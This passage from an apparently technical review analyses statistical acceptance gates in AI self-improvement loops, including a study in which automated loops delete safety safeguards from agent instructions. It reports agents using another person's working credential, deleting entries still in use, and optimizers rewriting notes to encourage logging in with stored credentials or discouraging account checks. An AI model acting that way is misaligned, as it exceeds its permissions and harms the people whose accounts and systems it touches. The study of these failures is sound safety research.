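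An experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, shows how many good candidates such rules can reject. Cai and colleagues generated 288 outputs in three ways and judged them with a related rule based on confidence bounds. The target was a gain of at least 0.05 from failed tasks and an average change of at most 0.50 on solved ones. In repeated tests on separate tasks, an estimated 26% to 39% of outputs met the target, depending on how the agent had generated them, though these estimates were very uncertain. Only 2 of the 288 had passed the original validation, which used 48 tasks for each decision.

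One rejected candidate's estimated gain from failed tasks was 0.146, almost three times the target, but the lower confidence bound was only 0.038. Further runs confirmed that the candidate improved the agent's overall score on the separate tasks by at least 0.056.

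## Noisy gates and reused test data

Any gate that estimates a score from a limited number of test items can reject good candidates, as Cai and colleagues' rule can. If a candidate solves 70% of all the tasks it might face, its score on 100 randomly chosen tasks will typically be off by about 4.6 percentage points. Using more items reduces that error but doesn't remove errors that all the judges share.

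### How noise adds up across gates

A noisy gate's level, α, is the highest chance that it passes a candidate that lacks the property it tests for. Its power is the chance that it passes a candidate that has the property by a stated amount. When every gate has a known level, statisticians call the all-gates rule an intersection-union test.

Suppose five gates each have a level of 5%, and a candidate is unsafe. The safety gate passes it at most 5% of the time, and the other four gates can only lower its chances. The same is true whichever property is missing, so the whole rule also has a level of 5%, even if the gates' errors are correlated. A rule that accepted candidates for passing any one of the five gates would need a correction for multiple testing, because a candidate with none of the properties would have five chances to pass, for a total risk of up to 25%.

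A good candidate can fail at any of the five gates. If each gate has a power of 80% and the errors are independent, the rule accepts only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of good candidates. If the errors are correlated, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

To guarantee an overall power of 80%, the designer can divide the permitted 20% of false rejections equally among the gates. With five gates, each is allowed 4% and so needs a power of 96%. The last column below assumes a significance level of 5% and normally distributed errors.

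| Gates | Overall power if each has 80% | Power each needs for 80% overall | Test items needed, relative to one gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 3 | 51% | 93.3% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 33% | 96% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 11% | 98% | 2.2 |

If every gate uses the same test items, ten gates need little more than twice as many items as one gate. Power drops severely only when the designer adds gates without adding data.

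Zero tolerance is especially strict when scores are noisy. Even if an edit leaves six categories as good as before, noise can make each one appear to fall half the time. The edit then has the same 1 in 64 chance of passing as a random edit at six thresholds. A tolerance of 1.75 standard errors raises the chance of passing each gate to 96% and the chance of passing all six to 78%.

### Guardrail metrics in online experiments

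Technology companies apply an all-gates rule when they test a change on some users and compare them with a control group. A guardrail metric is one that the company is unwilling to let fall by more than a set amount. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule at Spotify, the music streaming company. It recommends shipping a change only if:

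1. at least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, is significantly better;
2. every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, is significantly above the lowest level the company would tolerate;
3. no metric is significantly worse;
4. no quality check suggests that the experiment itself went wrong, for instance by putting too many users in one group.

The second and third conditions both guard against harm, but with very little data the second blocks nearly every change and the third blocks almost none, because almost nothing is statistically significant. A search that rejects a candidate only after a significant drop will therefore pass more harmful edits as its test set gets smaller.

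Schultzberg and colleagues prove that each guardrail can use the full level α, for the reason given above. The success metrics need a correction because passing any one of them is enough, so each of the *S* metrics is tested at α/*S*. Conditions 3 and 4 can also raise false alarms, and at a fixed level, more data doesn't make those false alarms rarer. By Schultzberg and colleagues' formula, a rule with five guardrails, a 5% total chance of a false alarm from those conditions and a target of 80% overall power needs about 97.4% power on each of the other tests.

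*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) points out that the separate decision to abort an experiment does need a correction across all the metrics. If any one bad metric is enough to stop the experiment, each added metric is another chance of a false alarm.

These guarantees cover one proposed change, not a search that tests thousands. If a search picks the candidate with the highest score, that score is no longer a fair estimate of the candidate's true performance.

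### The winner's curse

The best of several noisy scores usually overstates the truth, because a candidate with a lucky error is more likely to come first. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the size of this winner's curse for a loop that scores *K* candidates on the same fresh items and picks the best. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains, and *e* the standard deviation of each candidate's own measurement error. The measured gains then have a spread of σ = √(*s*² + *e*²), of which a share *h*² = *s*²/σ² is real. On average, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by

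(1 − *h*²) × σ × κ,

where κ is the expected highest value among *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The formula assumes that true gains and errors are normally distributed. Breeders know *h*² as heritability.

For example, suppose *s* is 5 points and, for any two candidates, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of items. With 16 test items, *e* is about 5.6 points, so the best of four candidates looks 4.3 points better than it is, and the best of sixteen looks 7.4 points better. With 256 items and four candidates, the overstatement falls to 0.4 points.

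The formula covers the best-scoring candidate whether or not the loop accepts it. The scores of accepted candidates can be overstated more, especially when most proposals are harmful. For example, a single candidate that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard error looks like an improvement about 16% of the time, and when it does, its score is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

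### Reusing a small selection set

Hu and Tang had Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters rewrite their own instructions. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school math problems (GSM8K). In each generation the model wrote four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on a selection set. Hu and Tang used the same selection set throughout and measured the true result on 600 separate items.

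Most proposals lowered accuracy, though the first rewrites often helped on TREC, where the starting instruction was just "Classify the question." After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task. The average proposal lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model as the proposer made little difference.

Hu and Tang then fixed the design and hypotheses of a new study in advance and did eight runs for each combination below. The overstatement is the final selection-set score minus held-out accuracy, in points.

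| Task and model | Overstatement, 16 items | Overstatement, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The 16-item selection set overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points, and the larger set overstated it by 1 to 5. On Banking77, loops using the 16-item set raised their scores on that set by 12.5 points, while true accuracy fell slightly. The larger set required sixteen times as many evaluations and clearly improved the final instruction only on TREC.

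Reuse may also make a loop stricter over time, because later candidates have to compete with the incumbent's inflated score, as they do with a lucky score under a record anchor. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. In the runs where they scored every candidate on the held-out items, the share that looked better than the incumbent fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20. The number of real improvements that lock-in blocked is hard to determine, because 14% of the late candidates showed true gains too small to distinguish from zero.

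Two widely used prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, had the same problem. GEPA uses a language model to rewrite the instruction based on its failures, then returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 generates a fixed set of instructions and uses earlier scores to choose which to test next. Hu and Tang ran both with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 16 validation items.

| Optimizer and task | Gain on the 16 validation items | Gain on held-out items |
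|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 |

With 256 validation items, GEPA's two figures differed by at most 3 points, but its true gain didn't grow with the larger set, probably because testing each version used so much of the budget. In a longer comparison on equal budgets, GEPA found 91 programs with 16 items and only 9 with 256. MIPROv2 tested about the same pool of instructions with either set size, and the larger set raised its true gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points. These findings don't undermine GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

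A developer who only wants an accurate report of progress can score the first and latest versions on 64 items that the loop never uses for selection. In loops with 16 selection items, this removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The scoring took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the loop's normal budget.

### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

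A margin, such as TAME's, rejects small lucky gains. A paired test instead runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same items. An item is a win if only the candidate gets it right and a loss if only the incumbent does. Items that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats the test as a series of bets. The candidate starts with a wealth of 1, which grows by half after each win and falls by half after each loss. The loop accepts the candidate if this wealth reaches 20. If wins are no more likely than losses, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The loop can therefore check the wealth after every item and stop early. Eight wins in a row are enough, but a single loss raises the number of wins needed to ten.

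In one experiment, small Qwen2.5 models gave partly random answers and there was no large improvement to find. Keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not improve results on separate items. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. Under keep-if-better, the weakest model's score fell by 4.9 points, but the strongest model's score did not fall despite the useless edits.

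When ZayxShawn instead included one large improvement among the proposals, PACE found it in every run and accepted nothing else. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did the same, so PACE's main advantage there was stopping early. When the improvement was smaller, at 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average, while keep-if-better gained all 18.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, add protection against regressions. Their loop edits a skill document, which tells an agent how to carry out a kind of task. Suppose a candidate has *w* wins and ℓ losses, and the incumbent solves *N* items. SAGE accepts the candidate only if all three of these conditions hold:

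1. *w* − λℓ > 0, where λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins it takes to make up for a loss;
2. the wins are statistically convincing, meaning that a result at least this good would have a probability below α if each win or loss had a λ/(1 + λ) chance of being a win;
3. ℓ/*N* ≤ τ, so the edit breaks no more than a set share of the items the agent already solves.

With λ at 1, eight wins and no losses give a probability of 0.4% in the second condition, while five wins and three losses give 36%. For any α up to 50%, a candidate that meets the second condition also meets the first. The first condition is therefore a slack gate, and in practice SAGE has two gates that use the same data.

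Under keep-if-better, accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the items that the agent had already solved, depending on which of the four models and which benchmark was used. Under SAGE, the range was 0% to 5.1%. This low rate is not very surprising, since the third condition caps the same quantity on the validation items. The final scores are better evidence for SAGE, which scored highest in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark and beat keep-if-better by an average of 8.7 points.

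Hu and Tang found no such advantage. They tested three alternatives to keep-if-better. The first was a standard paired test at the 5% level. The second, select-then-confirm, picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The third, the Bayes gate, adjusts each measured gain using the average effect of proposals in earlier pilot runs. The table shows the total number of edits accepted in 32 runs and the average true gain in points.

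| Rule | Edits accepted, 16 items | Gain, 16 items | Edits accepted, 64 items | Gain, 64 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 69 | 7.2 | 111 | 9.3 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5.6 | 60 | 8.6 |
| Bayes gate | 50 | 5.0 | 82 | 8.1 |
| Paired test | 3 | 2.0 | 28 | 7.7 |

With 16 items, the average shortfalls of select-then-confirm and the Bayes gate could be due to chance. The paired test failed because it needs at least five wins and no losses to accept anything, which a 16-item set rarely produces. With 64 items, it nearly caught up.

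The designs of the two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

- **The rule.** None of Hu and Tang's alternatives gave extra weight to broken items. In SAGE, the comparison of wins and losses without the significance test accounted for 6.2 of the 8.7 points, and the test added the other 2.5. Most of SAGE's advantage may therefore come from preventing regressions.
- **The starting point.** Hu and Tang's main loops began with a one-sentence instruction, and on TREC a few early edits brought large gains. A strict rule loses a lot by rejecting one of those. An agent's skill document contains more working behavior that an edit can break.
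- **Tuning.** Wang and colleagues tuned λ, α and τ on held-out data, whereas keep-if-better has nothing to tune.
- **The strength of the evidence.** Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance and reported the variation over eight runs. The SAGE results give one score per setting, with no error bars and no score for the starting document. They therefore don't show how much of the lead came from better edits and how much from avoiding damage.

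Winning 20 comparisons out of 20 is unlikely to be luck, so SAGE probably helps on its own tasks. Hu and Tang's results are a good reason to doubt that a significance test alone will improve a loop with a very small selection set. Running SAGE's rule in their loop would be a useful next experiment.

### Error budgets for a whole run

PACE and SAGE each limit the risk of a false acceptance in a single decision. With a 5% limit, 300 decisions on candidates that bring no gain can still produce up to 15 false acceptances on average. Reusing the test items can raise that number, because neither guarantee covers a proposer that has adapted to those items.

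Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of even one false acceptance during the whole run. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. The statistical version replaces the proof with a test. It starts with an error budget δ, such as 5%, and one possible schedule gives the *k*th test a level of

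α*ₖ* = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

The first test then has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These levels never add up to more than 5%, however many tests the loop runs, so the chance of any false acceptance is at most 5%. Failed attempts also use up part of that 5%. The guarantee requires each test's evidence to be valid given all the data and results the loop has already used. One way to meet this requirement is to draw new test items after the candidate is final.

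The evidence required grows slowly from test to test. Under PACE's betting rule, a candidate would need ten straight wins to pass the first test, 19 to pass the tenth and 31 to pass the hundredth. But a loop with a fixed number of items per test will still miss more small improvements as testing continues. In one simulated case, the chance of accepting a modest improvement was 29% at a 5% significance level and under 5% at the level used for the tenth test.

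Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 searches for good settings of a numerical integration program. A rule that accepted any candidate with a better score on eight tasks made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. The budgeted rule made none and had a final success rate of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the first rule, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. A rule that tested every candidate at the 5% level also made no false acceptances in these simulations, and it used fewer evaluations than the budgeted rule.

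In another set of simulations, the budget did cut false acceptances compared with testing at a constant 5%. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of edits that had no effect, and the budgeted rule ended with lower scores. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this gate but leaves it out of the live coding experiments because it took too long.

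*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes TRUST, a method with a less demanding goal. It limits the expected share of accepted updates that are harmful, meaning that they lower the true score by at least a set tolerance. If the loop has already accepted *R* updates, a test at level α uses only α/(*R* + 1) of the budget. After four acceptances, for example, a harmful update would be only one of five accepted, so the test uses α/5.

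With a budget of 30% spread evenly over 30 rounds, the first test has a level of 1%. The level rises to 2% after one acceptance and 5% after four, subject to a cap. In the Statistical Gödel Machine, levels only fall. TRUST also uses a language model to assign more of the budget to promising candidates, and the guarantee holds even if it assigns the budget poorly.

TRUST requires more evidence when the next item is likely to be one it has used before. The guarantee assumes that this correction for reuse is large enough, and Gao and colleagues have no method for calculating the right size from data.

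Gao and colleagues compared the methods on three benchmarks with two models, using five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. The table below shows the averages over all six combinations. They ran two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine, and the table includes only the better one.

| Rule | Gain in points | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
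| Keep-if-better | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

TRUST's lead over keep-if-better is small, and keep-if-better gained more in two of the six settings. TRUST's clearer benefit is stability, since the largest drop in true score during a run averaged 5.0 points under keep-if-better and 0.05 under TRUST. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted almost nothing, but this comparison used cautious tests, and a sharper test might have done better.

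TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings used, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lose 10 points or more each. Smaller losses don't count as harmful, and they could build up, as they do under an incumbent anchor, because TRUST compares each candidate with the incumbent.

These methods each test a single score, but a rule that requires a candidate to pass every gate could use the same budgets. If every gate tests a candidate at level α*ₖ*, the combined rule also has level α*ₖ*, so each candidate draws on the budget once, however many gates it must pass.

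### A rising score and a falling truth

Even with perfect measurement, a gate can accept updates that make a program worse. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a score with a time limit can rise in every round while the true score falls. Suppose a program can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly, and the gate counts only correct answers that arrive within the limit. If each update makes the program fast enough on one task but breaks another that was still too slow, the gate's score rises by one while the number of tasks the program can solve falls by one.

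| Accepted updates | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A keep-if-better gate accepts all five updates. A no-regression gate on each task would also accept them, whichever anchor it used, because the tasks that break were already failing under the time limit. If each update instead sped up eight tasks and broke eight others, it would also meet SAGE's three conditions at the 5% level with λ = 1, because the gate would count eight wins and no losses.

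The proof shows that this decline is possible, but not how often it happens in practice. The decline can occur without random error or a program written to fool the gate, so neither a larger test set nor a smaller error budget prevents it. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for everyday decisions and occasionally retesting with a longer one. In the example, retesting with any limit long enough for the slow answers would show the loss after the first update.

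## Properties that no gate measures

The time-limited gate in the last example worked exactly as designed, but no gate tested whether the program could still solve its tasks slowly.

A set of gates covers a property if a candidate that loses the property becomes less likely to pass. Coverage is different from validity, which is how well a gate tests for its own property. Suppose a customer-service agent has perfect gates for accuracy, speed and safety but none for politeness. A rude agent would pass as easily as a polite one. When wrong code passes a test suite, the designer can write better tests of the same behavior. But better tests of accuracy wouldn't catch rudeness, so here the designer has to notice that a gate is missing.

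Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat coverage as the number of measured properties divided by the number that matter. They argue that coverage falls as agents get more tools, because the designer cares about how each pair of tools works together as well as about each tool. If every pair matters, 5 tools give 5 + 10 = 15 properties and 20 tools give 20 + 190 = 210. With three gates per tool, each measuring a different property, coverage would be 100% for 5 tools and 29% for 20.

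They also count a single end-to-end score as covering only one property, which seems to understate what a gate can cover. A pass-or-fail test of a whole task can reject a candidate for a fault in any of the 210 properties, if that fault makes the task fail.

### Why omitted properties tend to fall

An omitted property could in principle stay where it is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain premises it falls as far as it can:

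1. The designer cares about *L* attributes, and the true value *U* rises whenever any one of them rises.
2. The attributes share a limited budget. A state *s* is possible only if its total cost *C*(*s*) is within the budget, and raising any attribute raises the cost.
3. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
4. The search maximizes a proxy, a score that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others.
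5. The search keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be.

If the search settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level in that state. If one were higher, the search could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy would not yet have been at its maximum.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, optimizing the proxy brings those two to 7.07 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. If the system started with 2 of each measured attribute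 and 6 of each omitted one, its total falls from 16 to 14.1. If it started with only 4 of each omitted attribute, its total rises from 12 to 14.1, even though it loses all its diversity and well-being.

So the theorem shows that omitted attributes reach their minimum, but not that the result is worse than the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the true value falls below any chosen threshold. The lowest possible level of some omitted attribute must be low enough, and there must be no direction in which the search could move forever without either running out of budget or making the true value unacceptable. This tends to hold when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value, or uses more of the budget, than the one before.

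In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the second condition is too strong, because it excludes any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, and optimizing a proxy can do harm under those measures too. Neth also finds it too weak, because even when it holds, the harm depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In one of Neth's examples, optimizing the proxy does no harm. Let the true value be *x* + 2*y*, the budget *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and the proxy *y*, with neither attribute below zero. The search drives *x* to zero, which is also the best state, because each unit of *x* given up makes room for a unit of *y* that is worth twice as much.

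Other exceptions matter more for automated search. The search doesn't push down an unmeasured property that uses none of the shared budget, though nothing keeps that property up either. Some unmeasured properties improve along with measured ones, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. A search that stops early may never reach the harmful stage.

The search gains nothing by exceeding a gate's fixed threshold. In the earlier example with ten units of effort, a third property without a gate would get none, because any unit spent on it would lower the objective. So the pressure on omitted properties comes mainly from whatever the loop maximizes.

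Wang and Huang have a milder version, adapted from a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers with several duties. Their agent responds partly to its score and partly to what the designer wants, so omitted properties get too little effort rather than none. Suppose two properties are equally valuable, quality grows with the square root of effort, and the agent weights the score and the true goal equally. The measured property then has twice the effective weight of the omitted one and gets four times the effort. The omitted property gets 20% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%, which lowers its quality by 37% but the combined quality of both properties by only 5%. A language model that proposes edits is probably closer to this agent than to a pure maximizer, because it has learned from human work what good code and good instructions look like.

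*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that measuring everything isn't enough if the search maximizes a sum with the wrong weights. Suppose the true value is 2*a* + *b*, the objective is *a* + 2*b*, and *a* and *b* share ten units of effort. The search puts all ten into *b*, so the true value is 10 instead of a possible 20. A gate requiring *a* to be at least 6 would raise it to 16. The paper proves only that harmful weights exist, not that designers are likely to choose them.

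### Spare safeguards

Redundancy is harder to protect, because a designer can have a valid gate for a harm and still lose safeguards against it. While one safeguard works, deleting another doesn't change how often the harm occurs, so the gate passes the deletion. That pass is correct, because the new version is safe at that moment.

The number of spare safeguards is the smallest number of deletions that would raise the harm above an acceptable limit. By this count, a system that would become unsafe after one deletion has one spare safeguard, and a system that is already unsafe has none.

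Suppose an agent that clears out old files has three safeguards. Safeguard A makes it ask the owner first, and safeguard B makes it check whether a file is in use. Either one is enough on its own. Safeguard C, a general warning to be careful, only halves the harm. The limit is 5%.

| Safeguards left | Risky tasks that end in harm | Spare safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0% | 2 |
| A and B | 0% | 2 |
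| A and C, or B and C | 0% | 1 |
| A only, or B only | 0% | 1 |
| C only | 30% | 0 |
| None | 60% | 0 |

If a search deletes C and then B, the harm rate stays at zero, so the harm gate passes both edits. The gate rejects the deletion of A, but the agent now depends on that single safeguard. If a later change makes the agent ignore each instruction independently with probability one half, A alone fails half the time, whereas A and B together would fail a quarter of the time.

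A no-regression gate on harm wouldn't help, whichever anchor it used, because every version before the last deletion has the same score. A larger test set would only confirm that the harm rate is zero.

### Measuring the loss in *Masked Erosion*

So and colleagues tested this in two simulated settings. In one, AppWorld, an agent writes code to complete tasks in apps such as email and shopping. Its notes contain login details, and in the risky tasks the note for the app it needs holds another person's working credential. The agent's instructions had four safeguards. The notes named each credential's owner, and three rules required the agent to check a credential against the user's own, to check the account after logging in, and never to act for anyone else. A fixed program, with no AI judge, detected misuse.

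In the other setting, OpsSim, the agent clears stale entries from a computer system, and the notes include a suggested shortcut that would delete an entry still in use. The four safeguards in this setting are to stay within the request, ask the owner, avoid administrator rights, and do a dry run before deleting an entry.

So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 combinations of safeguards in each setting. These are some of the AppWorld results with their main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

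| Safeguards left | Risky tasks with misuse |
|---|---|
| All four | 0% |
| Owner names only | 0% |
| Credential check only | 0.8% |
| Account check and general rule | 5.8% |
| General rule only | 16.7% |
| Account check only | 41.7% |
| None | 69.2% |

With the limit at 5%, either the owner names or the credential check was enough alone, so the full set had two spare safeguards. The figure for the account check is too high because the detection program counted the check itself as misuse of the account. Without that counting error, the full set would have three spare safeguards.

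Deletions caused new misuse in 1.6% of risky tasks when they left the agent within the limit, and in 42.2% when they did not. A typical batch in the experiment had only four risky tasks, so the smaller effect would show up in about 6% of decisions.

So and colleagues then ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, a program proposed deleting a random safeguard in each of eight rounds, and the gate compared the versions with and without it on a new batch of tasks, usually 40. The experiment therefore shows which deletions gates let through, but not how often a real proposer would suggest them.

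In AppWorld with DeepSeek, the keep-if-better rule, which used only task success, accepted 48% of the proposed deletions. Five of its six loops ended above the harm limit, and four of those had no safeguards left. A paired significance test on task success accepted 4%, and none of its six loops became unsafe.

### Deletions that pass by chance and deletions that help

The safeguards in AppWorld had little effect on task success, so most deletions that passed did so by luck. Let *g* be the average gain in success from a deletion, σ the standard deviation of the gain on one task, and *n* the number of tasks in a batch. The gain in standard errors is

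*z* = *g*√*n*/σ.

Keep-if-better accepts the deletion with probability of about Φ(*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A paired test at the 5% level accepts it with probability of about Φ(*z* − 1.645). If the deletion has no effect, *z* is zero and these probabilities are 50% and 5%. In practice, ties lower the first probability.

A significance test therefore slows chance deletions but doesn't stop them. Using separate trial runs, So and colleagues built a simulator of the gates and fixed its predictions before the loops began. Extended to longer searches, those predictions imply that 19% of AppWorld loops using the paired test would be unsafe after 64 rounds, and 77% after 200. The test is also slow to accept good edits. In simulated decisions, it accepted one real gain of 7.5 points only 8% of the time, while keep-if-better accepted it 96% of the time.

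In the other regime, deleting a safeguard produces a real gain, because safeguards can take up time and an agent that skips them may finish more tasks. If *z* is 3, keep-if-better accepts the deletion almost every time, and the paired test accepts it about 91% of the time. When So and colleagues allowed the OpsSim agent only three steps per task, it solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Seven of 12 loops became unsafe with the paired test, compared with 11 of 12 with keep-if-better.

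With more data, a test can detect smaller real gains, so it also accepts the deletion of safeguards that lower task success only slightly. So and colleagues controlled the size of this effect by allowing four steps and having the owner leave some of the agent's questions unanswered, so that asking the owner lowered task success by a known amount. The table shows how many loops with the paired test became unsafe.

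| Success lost by asking the owner | 20 tasks per batch | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | – | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8 points | – | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15 points | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | – |

At a loss of 15 points, all six harnesses stayed safe with batches of 20, and none did with batches of 40. This is mostly because the test rejects any candidate with fewer than five wins. Deleting the rule wins about three tasks in a batch of 20 and five or six in a batch of 40.

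The simulator predicted the direction, but it also predicted that about two of the six loops with batches of 20 would fail, so the clean split was partly luck. The 120-task results are weaker evidence because those batches repeated tasks from a pool of only 60 ordinary ones. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances.

More test data normally fixes a noisy gate, but it didn't help here because no gate measured the harm. With more data, the test measured task success more accurately and correctly showed that the agent did better without the safeguard.

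### Adding a harm gate

The obvious fix is to test for the harm as well. The table compares several versions that So and colleagues tried, using results from AppWorld with DeepSeek and six loops per rule. Apart from the paired test, each rule also requires the candidate to solve more tasks than the incumbent.

| Rule | Loops that became unsafe | Average spare safeguards left | Misuse with a weaker model |
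|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| No new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| No new harm in 120 extra runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Safe with any one safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired test on task success | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The harm gates prevented most of the immediate danger. The batch check found new harm in 14 of the 18 batches where a deletion made the agent unsafe, but in only 2 of the 29 where another safeguard still worked. With 120 extra runs, no loop became unsafe, but five of the six ended with only one spare safeguard.

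In a version of OpsSim with four kinds of trap and one safeguard for each, with no overlap between safeguards, the larger harm gate rejected all 23 deletions that the task scores would have allowed. But five of the six loops that checked only the batch became unsafe, because each batch contained too few traps of any one kind.

So and colleagues also ran the final harnesses with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model (last column of the table). In one loop, the batch check had accepted the deletion of three of the four original safeguards, one after another, leaving only the credential check. This harness misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek, which was within the limit, but in 57.5% with Qwen3-30B. The original four safeguards had kept Qwen3-30B's rate at zero.

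The weaker model, Qwen3-30B, needed the harness to name the owner, a safeguard that was redundant for DeepSeek. Misuse occurred in 2 of 200 runs when the harness named the owner and had at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 when the owner names were the only safeguard, and in 89 of 200 when they were missing. The count of spare safeguards for one model is therefore only a rough guide to what another model will do.

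How much this matters depends on how often people move a harness to another model without retesting it, and nobody knows how often that happens. Moving one can make sense. *Darwin Godel Machine*, a project in which a coding agent rewrites its own code, found an agent that solved 59.5% of coding tasks after being switched to a newer model, compared with 19% for the original agent. But few operators would choose Qwen3-30B for this job, because it solved only about 5% of the ordinary AppWorld tasks. With two more capable models, harnesses that were safe with DeepSeek had only 2.5 points more misuse if they came from loops without the paired test than if they came from loops with it.

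Strong models also avoid some harms without being told to. In a simulated retail service, So and colleagues deleted the rule that the agent must get the customer's confirmation before making changes, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. The erosion they describe requires a harm that the model wouldn't avoid on its own, several safeguards that the model follows reliably, and a later change that makes the lost safeguards necessary.

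So and colleagues registered 177 predictions, though they had already seen related results when they fixed three of the later sets of predictions. Of the 177, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, 7 held. Three others found effects in the predicted direction that fell short of the prediction, two found a stronger effect than predicted, and two found a harm gate weaker than predicted. These failures are therefore stronger evidence against the predicted effect sizes than against the mechanism, which follows almost directly from the definition of redundancy.

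### Freezing safeguards or removing them one at a time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to protect attributes that a proxy omits. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that gains in the measured ones are real gains. The other is to have a person revise the proxy regularly as the state changes, before the search has moved too far.

Freezing the safety text is a practical form of the first approach. Before each evaluation, the loop restores that text to the previous version's wording, but the proposer can change everything else. In four loops, So and colleagues tried this with a language model that freely rewrote the instructions to make the agent more efficient. The final instructions solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks on average, compared with 40% for the original instructions and 60% for those from similar loops under keep-if-better. The final instructions caused no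 misuse with DeepSeek and misuse in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B.

The designer has to know which text to freeze. One of the four loops added a tip outside the frozen section that discouraged "extra profile/account checks", which works against one of the frozen rules. The prompt optimizer GEPA had a similar problem. In three runs, it kept the rules about credentials word for word, but in two of them it rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored credentials. With Qwen3-30B, those two prompts led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none in 80 for the original prompt. The numbers are small, but they show that an agent's behavior can change even when the rules stay the same.

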